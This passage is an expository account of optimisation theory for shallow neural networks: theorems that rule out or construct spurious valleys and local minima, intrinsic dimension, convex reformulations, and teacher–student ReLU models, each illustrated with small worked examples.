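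The autoencoder is hard to use on large networks because it needs about 256 parameters for every parameter of the network it maps. Training it on a network of 4.9 million parameters took about 19 gigabytes of memory and up to eight hours. At the same rate, a language model with 7 billion parameters would need about 29 terabytes of memory. The supplement to *Globscope* suggests compressing or pruning the networks first. Mustaq and Tricoche also mapped ResNet-56 in three dimensions. The merge tree of that map showed more of how the minima relate to each other, but the number of points to evaluate again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

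A low reconstruction error shows that the map is accurate at the networks the autoencoder was trained on. Between them, the map shows the loss at whatever weights the autoencoder produces, and another autoencoder that reconstructs the runs equally well could produce different ones. The map is a curved sheet through parameter space, so the rule for flat slices still applies. A low path across it is a real path between the reconstructed networks, provided the loss does not rise between the sampled points, but a ridge between two runs may only mean that this sheet passes through a region of high loss.

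## Theorems that rule out spurious valleys

A ridge on a plot may have a path around it outside the plotted slice, and a finer grid cannot show whether it does. For one-hidden-layer networks, one can sometimes prove that such a path exists. The proofs start from an arbitrary setting of the weights and construct a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises, which rules out spurious valleys.

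These proofs need a wide enough hidden layer, and how wide depends on what the neurons can compute on the data. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2019), in *Spurious Valleys in One-hidden-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, measure this with a quantity they call intrinsic dimension. If it is finite, a sufficiently wide network has no spurious valleys, whatever the data distribution. The paper is the journal version of their 2018 paper, which calls the same kind of network "two-layer".

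### Two neurons and two data points

Take a ReLU network with one input, two neurons and no biases, and two data points, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. A neuron with a positive input weight is active only at x = 1, and one with a negative weight is active only at x = −1.

Start with input weights w = (1, 1) and output weights u = (0.5, 0.5). The network outputs 1 at x = 1, which is correct, and 0 at x = −1, so the mean squared error is 0.5. The following path leads to a global minimum:

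1. Move the output weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), keeping their sum at 1. The two neurons compute the same thing, so the output does not change.
2. Turn the second neuron's input weight from 1 to −1. Its output weight is zero, so the output still does not change.
3. Raise the second neuron's output weight u₂ from 0 to 1. The output at x = −1 is now u₂, so the error is (1 − u₂)²/2, which falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.

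The starting point is nevertheless a spurious local minimum. Any small change leaves both input weights positive, so the output at x = −1 stays at 0 and the error is at least 0.5. The gradient is zero because the network fits x = 1 exactly and neither neuron responds to x = −1. Gradient descent therefore never leaves this point, although no spurious valley exists.

Adding neurons does not remove this minimum. A network of a thousand neurons with positive input weights, whose contributions at x = 1 add up to 1, is at a local minimum for the same reason. Li and colleagues' paper on width describes a popular conjecture that wide networks have no suboptimal local minima, which a classical paper had stated as a theorem for networks with more neurons than samples. The conjecture is false for ReLU networks, so theorems about width have to establish something weaker, such as the absence of spurious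 valleys.

### Upper and lower intrinsic dimension

Each neuron contributes a function x ↦ ρ(w·x), which Venturi and colleagues call a filter function. The weighted sums of all filter functions form a linear space V, which contains every function that a single-output network of any width can compute.

The upper intrinsic dimension is the dimension of V, which is the largest number of linearly independent filter functions. Two functions count as the same if they agree on the data, so the dimension depends on both the data distribution and the activation function.

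The lower intrinsic dimension is the largest width p for which a network with p neurons can compute a function that p − 1 neurons cannot. When it is finite, that many neurons can compute every function in V. It is never larger than the upper dimension, because V has a basis of filter functions.

The quadratic activation ρ(z) = z² with two inputs shows the difference. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so the upper dimension is 3. Two neurons are enough for any such sum, however. For example,

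x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

and one neuron alone cannot produce this function, so the lower dimension is 2. With three neurons whose input weights are fixed in advance, one can reach every function in V by changing the output weights only. Two neurons also reach every function, but only if their input weights adapt to it.

| Activation | Data | Upper dimension | Lower dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
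| Linear, ρ(z) = z | n inputs, with a density | n | 1 |
| Quadratic, ρ(z) = z² | n inputs, with a density | n(n + 1)/2 | n |
| Any continuous ρ | N data points | at most N | at most N |
| ReLU | n ≥ 2 inputs, with a density | infinite | infinite |

The upper dimension is at most N for N data points because a function on those points is a list of N values. For continuous data, Venturi and colleagues prove that polynomials are the only activation functions with a finite upper dimension. Their lemma is stated for any number of inputs, but a ReLU network with a single input and no bias is an exception. Its neurons can compute only multiples of ρ(x) and ρ(−x), so the upper dimension is 2 even for continuous data. With two or more inputs, each new direction of w puts the kink of the ReLU in a new place, so the upper dimension is infinite.

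### The absence theorem and its proof

The main positive theorem covers any continuous activation function and any loss that is convex in the network's output. If the width p is at least the upper intrinsic dimension q, the loss landscape has no spurious valleys. The theorem applies to both the training loss and the population loss, provided q is finite.

The proof generalises the path in the example. We can treat each neuron's output on all the data as a vector φⱼ in a space of q dimensions. The network's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's output weights uⱼ.

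1. Check whether the p vectors span the whole space. If they do, go to step 4. If they do not, one of them must be a weighted sum of the others, φⱼ = Σ aₖφₖ, since there are at least q vectors.
2. Shrink uⱼ to zero while adding aₖuⱼ to the output weights of each other neuron k. The gains cancel the loss exactly, so the network's output does not change at any moment.
3. Neuron j now has no influence, so its input weights can move freely. Move them to a value whose vector lies outside the span of the other neurons' vectors. Such a value exists by the definition of q. The span has gained one dimension, so after at most q rounds the vectors span the whole space.
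4. Changing the output weights alone can now produce every function that the network can compute with any weights at all. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises on the straight line to the best ones.

Step 4 requires that some setting of the output weights minimises the loss. Such a setting always exists for squared error, but may not for the logistic loss, which is common in classification. If the network can classify every training example correctly, scaling up the output weights keeps lowering the loss without reaching a minimum. Petersen and Zech therefore assume in their version of the theorem that a global minimum exists.

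The proof turns the hidden layer into a fixed list of features, which leaves only a convex problem. Venturi and colleagues say that their results do not show how gradient descent behaves on a landscape without spurious valleys.

### One neuron for each data point

The upper dimension is at most N for N data points, so a training loss has no spurious valleys when p ≥ N. This holds for any continuous activation function and any data set, including one with random labels.

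The condition is demanding. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a network needs 60,000 neurons and about 48 million weights to meet it, compared with 79,400 weights for a network with 100 neurons. The theorem also gives little insight into learning, because with N independent features the output weights can fit any labels. Venturi and colleagues warn that their proof "bypasses all the geometric and algebraic properties" that matter for the population loss.

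Petersen and Zech prove the result for networks with biases and non-polynomial activation functions. Their proposition rules out spurious valleys, although they introduce it as showing that spurious local minima do not exist. Flat spurious minima can remain, for instance where every ReLU neuron is inactive on every training example and the output bias equals the average label.

Showing that width helps requires results for both wide and narrow networks, since narrow networks might have equally good landscapes. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for covering only wide networks, and prove both kinds of result for finite data. With at least N neurons there is no bad basin, their term for a non-global plateau surrounded by higher loss. With fewer than N neurons, strict local minima that are not global can exist. These examples must use activation functions other than ReLU, since ReLU networks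 have no strict minima.

The number N is a threshold for what can happen across all data sets, and a particular data set may need a smaller width. For example, a ReLU network with a single input and no biases needs only two neurons to rule out spurious valleys, however many data points there are, because its upper dimension is 2.

### Linear and quadratic networks

For polynomial activation functions, the upper dimension is finite even for continuous data, so the absence theorem covers the population loss. However, the required width is large. With n inputs, each power i in the polynomial adds one dimension for every monomial of degree i in n variables, and the number of these monomials grows like nⁱ. For a quadratic network with 784 inputs, the theorem would require 307,720 neurons.

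Venturi and colleagues therefore looked for better bounds in the two simplest cases. For linear networks, they prove that the squared error has no spurious valleys for any depth, width or data distribution, whereas the general theorem would require n neurons.

Their proof for one hidden layer first sets the output weights to their best values for the current input weights, so the loss depends only on which input directions the hidden layer passes on. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the correct outputs are 2x₁ and x₂, and a single hidden neuron has input weights (cos φ, sin φ). With the best output weights, the loss is 4 − 3cos²φ. At φ = 90° the neuron passes on only x₂, the loss is 4, and the gradient is zero. Turning the neuron towards φ = 0 steadily lowers the loss to 1, the minimum for one neuron. With more neurons, the proof turns one direction at a time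 towards the most useful direction that the hidden layer does not yet include.

Laurent and Brecht (2018) prove a stronger result in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*. If every hidden layer of a linear network is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, then all local minima are global for any convex differentiable loss. This rules out flat spurious minima as well as valleys. If the convex loss is not differentiable, suboptimal local minima can appear. The argument applies to both the training loss and the population loss, since each is a convex function of the product of the weight matrices.

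For quadratic networks with one output, Venturi and colleagues reduced the sufficient width from n(n + 1)/2 to 2n + 1, again for squared error and any data distribution. Such a network computes xᵀSx, where S = Σ uᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ is a symmetric n × n matrix. A symmetric matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors, so n neurons can represent any S. Venturi and colleagues attributed the factor of two between this width and their bound to technicalities in the proof. They also conjectured that a width proportional to the lower dimension is enough for any sufficiently regular activation function whose lower dimension is finite.

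### Sharper bounds for polynomial networks

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) removed the factor of two by proving that a quadratic network with n or more neurons has no spurious valleys for any smooth convex function of S. For 784 inputs, the sufficient width has fallen from 307,720 to 1,569 and now to 784. At any width below n, some smooth convex function of S produces spurious valleys.

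The proof works with the matrix S and then translates back to the weights. The loss is convex in S, so along the straight line from the current matrix to a better one, it falls until it is at least as low as at the better matrix. The weights can follow this line continuously if the eigenvalues of S stay distinct, because the eigenvectors then move continuously and each neuron can follow one of them. Two eigenvalues coincide only if two conditions hold at once. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the diagonal entries must be equal and the off-diagonal entry must be zero. A typical line never meets both conditions, so a tiny adjustment of the end points is enough to keep the eigenvalues distinct.

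These results apply to both finite datasets and continuous distributions. The squared error of a polynomial network depends on the inputs only through a finite number of averages, such as the average of x₁²x₂², and these averages are defined in both cases.

For a higher-power activation such as z⁵ with two inputs, the general theorem requires six neurons. Arjevani and colleagues show that three are enough to make every point other than a global minimum escapable, meaning that some path leads from it to a lower loss without the loss first rising. But with three or four neurons, some convex losses still have spurious valleys. In such a valley, the loss can always fall further as the weights grow without limit, but it never reaches the global minimum.

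A spurious valley therefore need not contain a local minimum. Arjevani and colleagues use this to correct Venturi and colleagues' lemma that spurious valleys imply spurious minima. The lemma is true only when every minimum is at a finite point.

The absence of spurious valleys also does not rule out spurious local minima, as the ReLU example showed, and polynomial networks of any width provide another case. Take a single quadratic neuron αw²x² that should output x², and start at w = 0, α = −1. Every nearby setting has a negative α, so its output is zero or negative and the loss cannot be lower. The point is therefore a spurious local minimum. It is not in a spurious valley, because raising α to 1 while w is still zero leaves the loss unchanged, and then raising w to 1 lowers the loss to zero. Arjevani and colleagues extend the construction to every even power and to arbitrarily many neurons.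 They also find an open set of starting points from which gradient flow can never reach the global minimum.

### Random input weights

The theorems so far guarantee a path from every starting point, but a random start is usually much better than the worst case. In the two-point example, the path has to change the sign of an input weight only if all the input weights have the same sign. With p neurons and random signs, this happens with probability 2^(1 − p), or about 0.2% for ten neurons. Otherwise the network already has both positive and negative input weights, and adjusting the output weights is enough to reach zero loss.

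Venturi and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about the population loss of networks with one output, biases and a positively homogeneous activation function such as ReLU. They draw each neuron's input weights and bias at random from the unit sphere. The excess loss is the network's loss minus the lowest loss that any function of the input could reach. That lowest loss comes from the part of the target that the input does not determine, such as noise in the labels.

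With high probability, there is a path from the random start to a small excess loss along which the loss never rises. A constant times (1/λ)·log(1/(λδ)) neurons are enough to bring the excess down to λ with probability 1 − δ. The excess at the end of the path therefore shrinks like 1/p in the width p, up to logarithmic factors. The path keeps the input weights fixed and moves the output weights in a straight line to their best values, as in step 4 of the earlier proof.

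This theorem also covers ReLU networks on continuous data, where the upper dimension is infinite and the absence theorem does not apply. Spurious valleys may exist there, but a wide network has a downward path from a random initialisation to a loss close to the best possible. In a second version, Venturi and colleagues require the target function to be an average over all possible neurons, with bounded weights. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because no single rate can hold for every target, however irregular.

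The path ends at a low loss, but not necessarily at a global minimum. The theorem also does not establish whether training both layers would follow this path. Training only the output weights is a convex problem, and gradient descent then does reach the end of the path. Venturi and colleagues note that this generally works worse in practice than training both layers, which may need fewer neurons for the same result. How much training both layers helps at a finite width was an open question when they wrote.

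### Barriers that shrink with width

Before the work on spurious valleys, Freeman and Bruna studied how far the loss must rise above c on a path between two ReLU networks whose losses are at most c (*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, 2017). For one hidden layer and the population loss, they proved an upper bound on this rise that shrinks towards zero as the width grows, so the sublevel sets become connected in the limit. The bound falls only like p^(−1/n), where p is the number of hidden neurons and n the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving it takes 1,024 times as many neurons.

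The link between width and barriers comes from approximation. If a network of width p can do almost as well with half of its neurons, the other half is free to take on the features of another network. Call the two networks A and B. The path then goes as follows:

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to a setting that uses only half of the neurons.
2. Give the idle neurons the input weights of the half that B would keep.
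3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's half to B's half.
4. Rearrange the neurons into B's order, using the idle ones as temporary storage, and then undo for B what step 1 did for A.

The loss is convex in the output weights, so along each straight segment of the path where only those weights change, it never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends. The other steps change neurons whose output weight is zero or move output weight from a neuron to an exact copy, so they leave the loss unchanged. The barrier is therefore no higher than the extra loss from halving the number of neurons in each network.

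For ReLU networks with squared error, a sampling argument limits that extra loss. Let B, a measure of total weight size, be the sum of |uⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ over all neurons. Draw p/2 neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to |uⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖, and average their suitably rescaled outputs. This average equals the original network's output in expectation, and its expected squared error is higher by at most 2B²·E‖x‖²/p. At least one draw has an error no higher than this expected value, so if B stays bounded, the barrier falls at least as fast as 1/p. This holds for both the training loss and the population loss.

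This is much faster than p^(−1/n), but it requires an assumption about the weights. Because of this assumption, the result does not rule out deep spurious valleys. Larger targets need larger weights, so for any fixed width one can choose data that make the bound arbitrarily weak. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) belongs to this line of work, which uses approximation rates to derive how fast barriers shrink.

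### Weight decay and convex reformulation

Most of these theorems leave out weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. With this penalty, steps 2 and 3 of the absence proof can raise the loss, because they change the size of the weights. However, Pilanci and Ergen showed in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) that, for a finite data set, training a sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network with squared error and weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex problem.

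The equivalence rests on three observations. Let the penalty be (β/2)·Σ(‖wⱼ‖² + uⱼ²) for a network with one output.

- Rescaling a neuron changes its penalty but not its function. The penalty is smallest when |uⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, where it equals β·|uⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖. One can therefore describe the neuron by the single vector v = |uⱼ|·wⱼ, with penalty β‖v‖, and the sign of uⱼ.
- On N data points, a ReLU neuron is active on some points and inactive on the rest. As long as this pattern stays the same, the neuron's output is a linear function of v.
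- Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign can merge into one by adding their vectors. The sum has the same pattern and gives the same output, and its penalty is no larger.

One vector for each pattern and sign is therefore enough. The squared error and the penalty are both convex in these vectors, and each pattern restricts its vector to a convex region, so the problem is convex and has no spurious minima. A solution can be converted back into optimal weights if the network has at least as many neurons as the solution uses, and there is always a solution that uses at most N + 1.

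But the convex problem can be enormous. For 100 data points in two dimensions there are at most 200 patterns, but for 1,000 points in ten dimensions there can be about 5 × 10²¹. The number of patterns grows polynomially with N when the dimension is fixed, and exponentially with the dimension.

In the two-point example there are only two patterns that matter. Let a be the total contribution of the neurons that respond to x = 1, and b that of the neurons that respond to x = −1. The convex problem is to minimise

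½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)² + β(a + b), with a and b at least 0.

For β = 0.1 the solution is a = b = 0.9, with a loss of 0.19. The original network with two neurons still has a spurious minimum, in which both neurons respond to x = 1, a is 0.9 and b is 0, at a loss of 0.595. A descending path leads out of it, slightly different from the earlier one. The second neuron shrinks to zero while the first grows to compensate, and both keep |u| = |w|, which leaves the penalty unchanged. The second neuron can then grow again with a negative input weight, while the loss falls to 0.19.

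*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2025) uses the convex problem to study how the set of optimal networks changes with width, again for finite data. The set changes at critical widths, from separate points in narrow networks to a single connected set in wide ones.

With two neurons, the example has exactly two optimal networks, because one neuron must respond to each data point, the penalty fixes the scale of each neuron, and the only remaining choice is which neuron responds to which point. No path of optimal networks joins them. Adding a third neuron makes such a path possible. The first neuron's contribution can be moved to the third, then the second's to the first, and finally the third's to the second. This swaps the roles of the first two neurons while the loss stays at 0.19 throughout.

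## Theorems that produce spurious minima and valleys

Venturi and colleagues' theorem on the absence of spurious valleys does not cover ReLU networks with two or more inputs on continuous data. For the squared error and non-negative activation functions such as ReLU, they also prove that some distribution of n-dimensional inputs and targets gives the loss a spurious valley if the width p is at most half the lower intrinsic dimension for n − 1 inputs.

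For any number M, one can choose the targets so that the lowest loss in the valley, an open region of parameter space, is at least M above the global minimum. Every path from the valley to a global minimum rises at least M above the valley's lowest loss. A method that only descends and starts near the bottom of the valley therefore never reaches a loss within M of the global minimum.

### Three data points that trap two neurons

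The mechanism appears even in a ReLU network with two inputs, two neurons and no biases. Suppose the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have target 1, and the point (0, 1) has target −2. A neuron's weighted sums at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are negatives of each other, so no neuron responds to both points. A network whose output weights are all positive cannot output a negative number. These two facts determine the lowest squared error, summed over the three points, for each combination of output weight signs.

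| Output weights | Lowest error | What the network misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 4 | The target −2 |
| One positive, one zero | 5 | The target −2 and one target 1 |
| One positive, one negative | 1 | One target 1 |
| Both negative | 2 | Both targets 1 |

The global minimum has an error of 1 and needs one output weight of each sign. Suppose a network has two positive output weights and an error of 4. On any continuous path to the global minimum, one output weight must pass through zero, where the error is at least 5. The same is true of every network with two positive output weights and an error below 5, and these networks form an open region of parameter space.

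Multiplying all the targets by 10 multiplies every error by 100, so the climb grows from 1 to 100. "Arbitrarily bad" therefore refers to the absolute loss. The climb remains one sixth of the error of a network that always outputs zero, which rises from 6 to 600.

### How the general distribution works

In the appendix to their paper, Venturi and colleagues build the same trap for wider networks:

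1. Toss a coin for each input. On heads, draw the first n − 1 coordinates at random, for instance from a Gaussian, and set the last one to zero. On tails, draw the last coordinate at random and set the others to zero.
2. Choose p neurons that depend only on the first n − 1 coordinates, give them positive output weights, and call their sum g₁. Choose them so that p − 1 neurons with positive output weights cannot come arbitrarily close to g₁.
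3. Let g₂ = β·ρ(xₙ), with β positive, and set the target to g₁ − g₂.

In the small example, the points with target 1 correspond to heads and the point with target −2 corresponds to tails. The coin flip separates the two parts of the task, since at least one part of the input is always zero.

For ReLU, g₁ needs all its neurons. In a plane, a ReLU neuron without a bias bends along only one line through the origin. A sum of p neurons that bend along p different lines therefore has p bends, so p − 1 neurons cannot reproduce it.

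For other activation functions, a suitable g₁ exists because the theorem requires the width p to be at most half the lower dimension. Any network is a sum of neurons with positive output weights minus another such sum. If p − 1 neurons with positive output weights could always replace p, each sum would need at most p − 1 neurons, so 2(p − 1) neurons would be enough to represent any network. This contradicts a lower dimension of at least 2p.

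The last step is to set the heights. Let ε be the smallest error that p − 1 positive neurons leave when they fit g₁. We scale up g₁ until ε is at least M, then choose β large enough that ignoring g₂ adds at least M more to the loss than dropping one neuron from g₁. For ReLU, the levels are now ordered as in the table. When all output weights are positive, the loss includes the error from ignoring g₂. When one of them reaches zero, the error in fitting g₁ adds at least ε. When one output weight is negative, the network fits g₂, and the loss is at most the error from the dropped neuron. The sigmoid is not zero at zero, so its proof needs an extra constant but otherwise works the same way.

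Since the lower dimension is infinite for ReLU, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and the sigmoid, Venturi and colleagues conclude that networks with these activations and two or more inputs can have arbitrarily bad spurious valleys at every width. For ReLU without biases, however, their derivation needs at least three inputs, because two inputs leave only one coordinate for g₁, and the lower dimension is then 2. The theorem does not cover tanh, because tanh takes negative values.

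For the quadratic activation z², the construction produces spurious valleys at every width up to n − 1. Arjevani and colleagues proved that n neurons are enough to rule them out, so n is the smallest width that does so for the squared error.

### Why the two theorems do not conflict

One theorem shows that, for any fixed set of N data points, ReLU networks of width N or more have no spurious valleys, whatever the targets are. The other shows that, for any fixed width p, some data distribution produces spurious valleys. The two results are compatible because that distribution is chosen after the width and must have more than p points.

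The three-point example has a spurious valley at width 2 but not at width 3. With three neurons, two can fit the targets of 1 while the third has zero output weight. The third neuron's input weights can turn towards (0, 1) without changing the loss, and lowering its output weight to −2 then reduces the error to 0. A spurious valley at width 3 requires different data, for example a g₁ with three bends.

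Neither theorem settles what happens when the distribution is continuous and fixed and the width grows. The absence theorem never applies to ReLU in that case, and the other theorem uses a different distribution for each width. The result on random input weights only partly fills this gap, because its constants depend on the target, and at a fixed width its guarantee is vacuous for some targets.

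### A single neuron with exponentially many minima

Researchers have known since at least 1996 that small networks can have bad landscapes. That year, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that for one sigmoid neuron with squared error and no output weight, n training examples with d inputs can produce ⌊n/d⌋^d separate local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down.

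The construction relies on the flat ends of the sigmoid. One of their examples has a single weight w and two data points, x = 10 with target 0.55 and x = 0.7 with target 0.25. The neuron fits the first point at w ≈ 0.02 and the second at w ≈ −1.57. Around w = −1.57, its output for the first point stays near 0. The loss therefore has a dip at each value, with a low ridge between them. The total squared error is about 0.06 at the first dip and 0.30 at the second.

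More examples on suitably different scales create more local minima. To get exponentially many, Auer and colleagues split the examples into d groups, each using a different input. The loss is then a sum of d separate functions, one for each weight, and every combination of their local minima is a local minimum of the whole loss. Ten examples with two inputs can give 5² = 25 local minima, and 100 examples with ten inputs can give 10¹⁰.

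These minima can occur only when the neuron cannot fit all the examples at once. If some weight vector fits them exactly, then moving away from it in a straight line never brings any output closer to its target. The loss never falls along such a line, so every local minimum is global. Replacing the squared error with the logistic loss makes the problem convex even when the neuron cannot fit the data. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data produce exponentially many minima.

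### Local minima on almost every data set

The constructions so far use data chosen to produce spurious minima or valleys. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves a result that holds for almost any data set. It considers one-hidden-layer networks with biases, one output, squared error, at least two neurons, and an activation function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, such as ReLU. If the data points are distinct and no linear model fits them perfectly, the training loss has infinitely many spurious local minima, with the same loss as the best linear model.

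The single neuron ρ(x − 1) exactly fits the points x = 0, 1, 2 with targets 0, 0, 1. The best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, with a summed squared error of 1/6. A ReLU network can compute this line on the data as ρ(x/2 + 5/6) − 1, since x/2 + 5/6 is positive at all three points. Let a second neuron compute ρ(1), with an output weight of zero. After any small change to the parameters, both neurons stay active at every point, so the output on the data is still a straight line and the error is at least 1/6.

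The general proof does the same with any number of neurons. It raises the biases until every neuron is active on all the data, which turns the network into a linear model. The activation function can be almost linear, for example with slopes of 1 and 1.001. Yun and colleagues conclude that the absence of spurious minima in linear networks is a fragile property and may not help much in understanding other networks.

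Their theorem also holds for networks with more neurons than data points, where spurious valleys cannot exist. The theorem's minima are flat, and one can leave them without increasing the error. In the example, the second neuron does not affect the output, so it can move to ρ(x − 1) without changing the error. Moving the output weights and output bias in a straight line to their best values then lowers the error from 1/6 to 0.

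### Flat minima in wide networks with smooth activations

Wide networks with smooth activations can also have spurious local minima, so the linear pieces of ReLU are not the only cause. The classical theorem had stated that wide sigmoid networks have none. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, tried to prove a result of this kind for smooth activations. They succeeded for one and two data points, could not prove it for three, and then found a counterexample.

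Their theorem covers networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation function only needs one point where its value and first two derivatives are all non-zero, so sigmoid and softplus qualify. If there are more than d²/2 + 3d/2 training examples, each with d input coordinates, then for almost all inputs there are targets for which the training loss has a spurious local minimum.

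Three data points and a sigmoid network with one hidden layer are enough to follow the argument. If all input weights are 0, all biases are −1 and each of the p output weights is 1/p, the network outputs about 0.27 for every input. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are 0.17, 0.47 and 0.17, which form a peak. The summed squared error is then 0.06.

A small change to the parameters can raise or lower the output everywhere, tilt it, or bend it. Raising or lowering it does not improve the fit because the errors add up to zero, and tilting it does not because the errors are symmetric. The sigmoid curves upwards at −1 and every output weight is positive, so a small change can only bend the output into a dip. The targets form a peak, so this makes the fit worse.

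The construction is impossible with two data points. Moving and tilting a line is enough to fit any two points exactly, so the network would not get stuck at a nonzero error.

One can escape by changing the sign of an output weight. All p neurons compute the same thing, so lowering one output weight below zero and raising another by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The two neurons can then take on small input weights in proportions that cancel the tilt, so that together they bend the output downwards and the error starts to fall. If the network has at least three neurons, there is a descending path to a global minimum by the absence theorem.

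Like the flat ReLU minima, the sigmoid example lies in the interior of a plateau whose edge slopes downwards, so it is a spurious minimum but not in a spurious valley. This is consistent with the paper on width by Li and colleagues, which says that with at least N neurons, an arbitrarily small perturbation from any point is enough to reach the start of a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum. On a plateau, the perturbation may raise the loss slightly, and the path then descends gently to the edge.

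The guarantee can already fail with N − 1 neurons, since for any N distinct one-dimensional inputs some targets produce a strict spurious minimum.

### From chosen data to ordinary data

Theorems about worst-case data show what one cannot prove without assumptions about the data, but not how often training fails. Venturi and colleagues point out that their valley has positive volume, so a random initialisation has some chance of landing in it. They do not estimate that chance, and they describe the result as a worst case.

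The proof limits the size of this valley. All the networks in it have positive output weights, because the loss must rise for any of these weights to change sign. If each output weight has a random sign, all p are positive with probability 2⁻ᵖ, which is a quarter for two neurons and about 0.1% for ten. The same landscape may have other valleys, which the theorem does not count.

The theorem of Ding and colleagues needs even more special targets. The errors have to cancel exactly, so for given inputs the set of suitable targets has zero volume, and a random change to the targets would almost surely break the construction. Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for sigmoid networks with one input, one output, more than five data points and at least as many neurons as data points. For these networks, the set of targets that produce a spurious minimum has positive volume.

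The proof merges all the hidden neurons into one, which gives a single-neuron network with a strict minimum. A strict minimum survives small changes to the data, which a flat one may not. The proof then changes the data slightly and splits the neuron again to recover a minimum of the wide network. Sun and colleagues note in their survey that it is still unknown whether adjusting the labels could remove such minima.

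The result of Yun and colleagues is the most relevant to ordinary data, since few real data sets are exactly linear. It proves that spurious minima exist, but a network reaches the ones they construct only if every neuron is active on every example. Random neurons usually respond to only some examples, so a typical random initialisation is outside that region. Assuming random data, a common simplification, does not remove spurious minima either. Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found them even with Gaussian inputs and targets that a network of the same kind can fit.

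Recent work on polynomial networks suggests that landscapes can be simpler under Gaussian data than under other data. Arjevani and colleagues found every critical point of quadratic networks trained to imitate another network on Gaussian inputs. They proved that other data distributions generally lead to exponentially more critical points, but critical points include saddles, so there need not be exponentially many spurious minima. They also show that once a polynomial network is wide enough for its functions to fill a region of positive volume, all spurious minima lie in a thin set of parameters that depends on the architecture and not on the data. Many training runs can still converge to a thin set, and some of these minima have basins of positive volume.

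Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks with one to five hidden neurons many times from random starts on a smooth artificial function of two inputs. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of the runs converged to flat minima in which at least two neurons had the same input weights, as in the sigmoid network example. When they added biases, almost all of these minima disappeared.

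## Teacher–student networks: spurious minima counted and classified

Spurious minima exist even when the data are very simple. In the teacher–student model, the inputs are Gaussian noise and a small network with known weights produces the labels. The lowest possible loss is zero, so it is easy to tell whether training has reached it. The loss also has an exact formula, which researchers use to find the minima, sort them into families and study how extra neurons affect them.

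### The model and its kernel

The teacher has M neurons with fixed weight vectors v₁, …, v_M, and the student has K neurons with trainable weight vectors w₁, …, w_K. In the basic version there are no biases and every output weight equals 1. The population loss is

L = ½ E[(Σₖ ρ(wₖ·x) − Σₘ ρ(vₘ·x))²],

where ρ is the ReLU and the coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Most studies take orthonormal teacher vectors, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A student with K ≥ M neurons can reach zero loss by copying the teacher, and "overparameterised" here means K > M. The number of data points plays no part.

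Fixing the output weights removes the scaling symmetry that other ReLU networks have, so this model can have strict spurious minima, each of which is a spurious valley. Venturi and colleagues' theorem about wide networks does not apply here.

Multiplying out the square turns the loss into a sum of terms that each involve two neurons. Each term needs the average product of two neurons' outputs, known as the kernel:

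k(w, v) = E[ρ(w·x) ρ(v·x)] = ‖w‖‖v‖ · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

where θ is the angle between w and v. To derive it, note that only the part of x in the plane of w and v matters. Both neurons are active when that part points into a wedge of angle π − θ, so the kernel is an integral of a product of two cosines over the wedge.

For two vectors of length 1 at a right angle, the kernel is 1/2π ≈ 0.159. At 60° it is (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/6.283 ≈ 0.304, at 0° it is 0.5, and at 180° it is zero because the two neurons are never active together. The whole loss is

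L = ½ Σ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ k(wᵢ, vₘ) + ½ Σ k(vₘ, vₙ),

with each sum over all pairs. If the teacher has one neuron and the student has one neuron of length 1 at 60° to it, the loss is 0.25 − 0.304 + 0.25 ≈ 0.196. The second sum draws student neurons towards teacher neurons, and the first pushes student neurons apart.

### Spurious minima from six neurons upwards

Safran and Shamir proved that this loss has spurious minima for orthonormal teachers when K = M, for every size from 6 to 20. They also proved it for K = M + 1 when M is 8 or between 10 and 19. No one had a formula for the minima, so they used a computer-assisted proof. Gradient descent gets very close to a critical point but almost never lands exactly on one. At the point where it stopped, they computed three bounds in high-precision arithmetic that avoids rounding errors: the gradient has length at most ε, every curvature is at least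 λ, and the third derivatives are at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + ½λt² − Bt³/6.

When ε is much smaller than λ, this is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss at this minimum is above zero.

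The result also holds for any larger number of inputs. In high dimensions, it holds for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weight vectors, because such vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equal in length.

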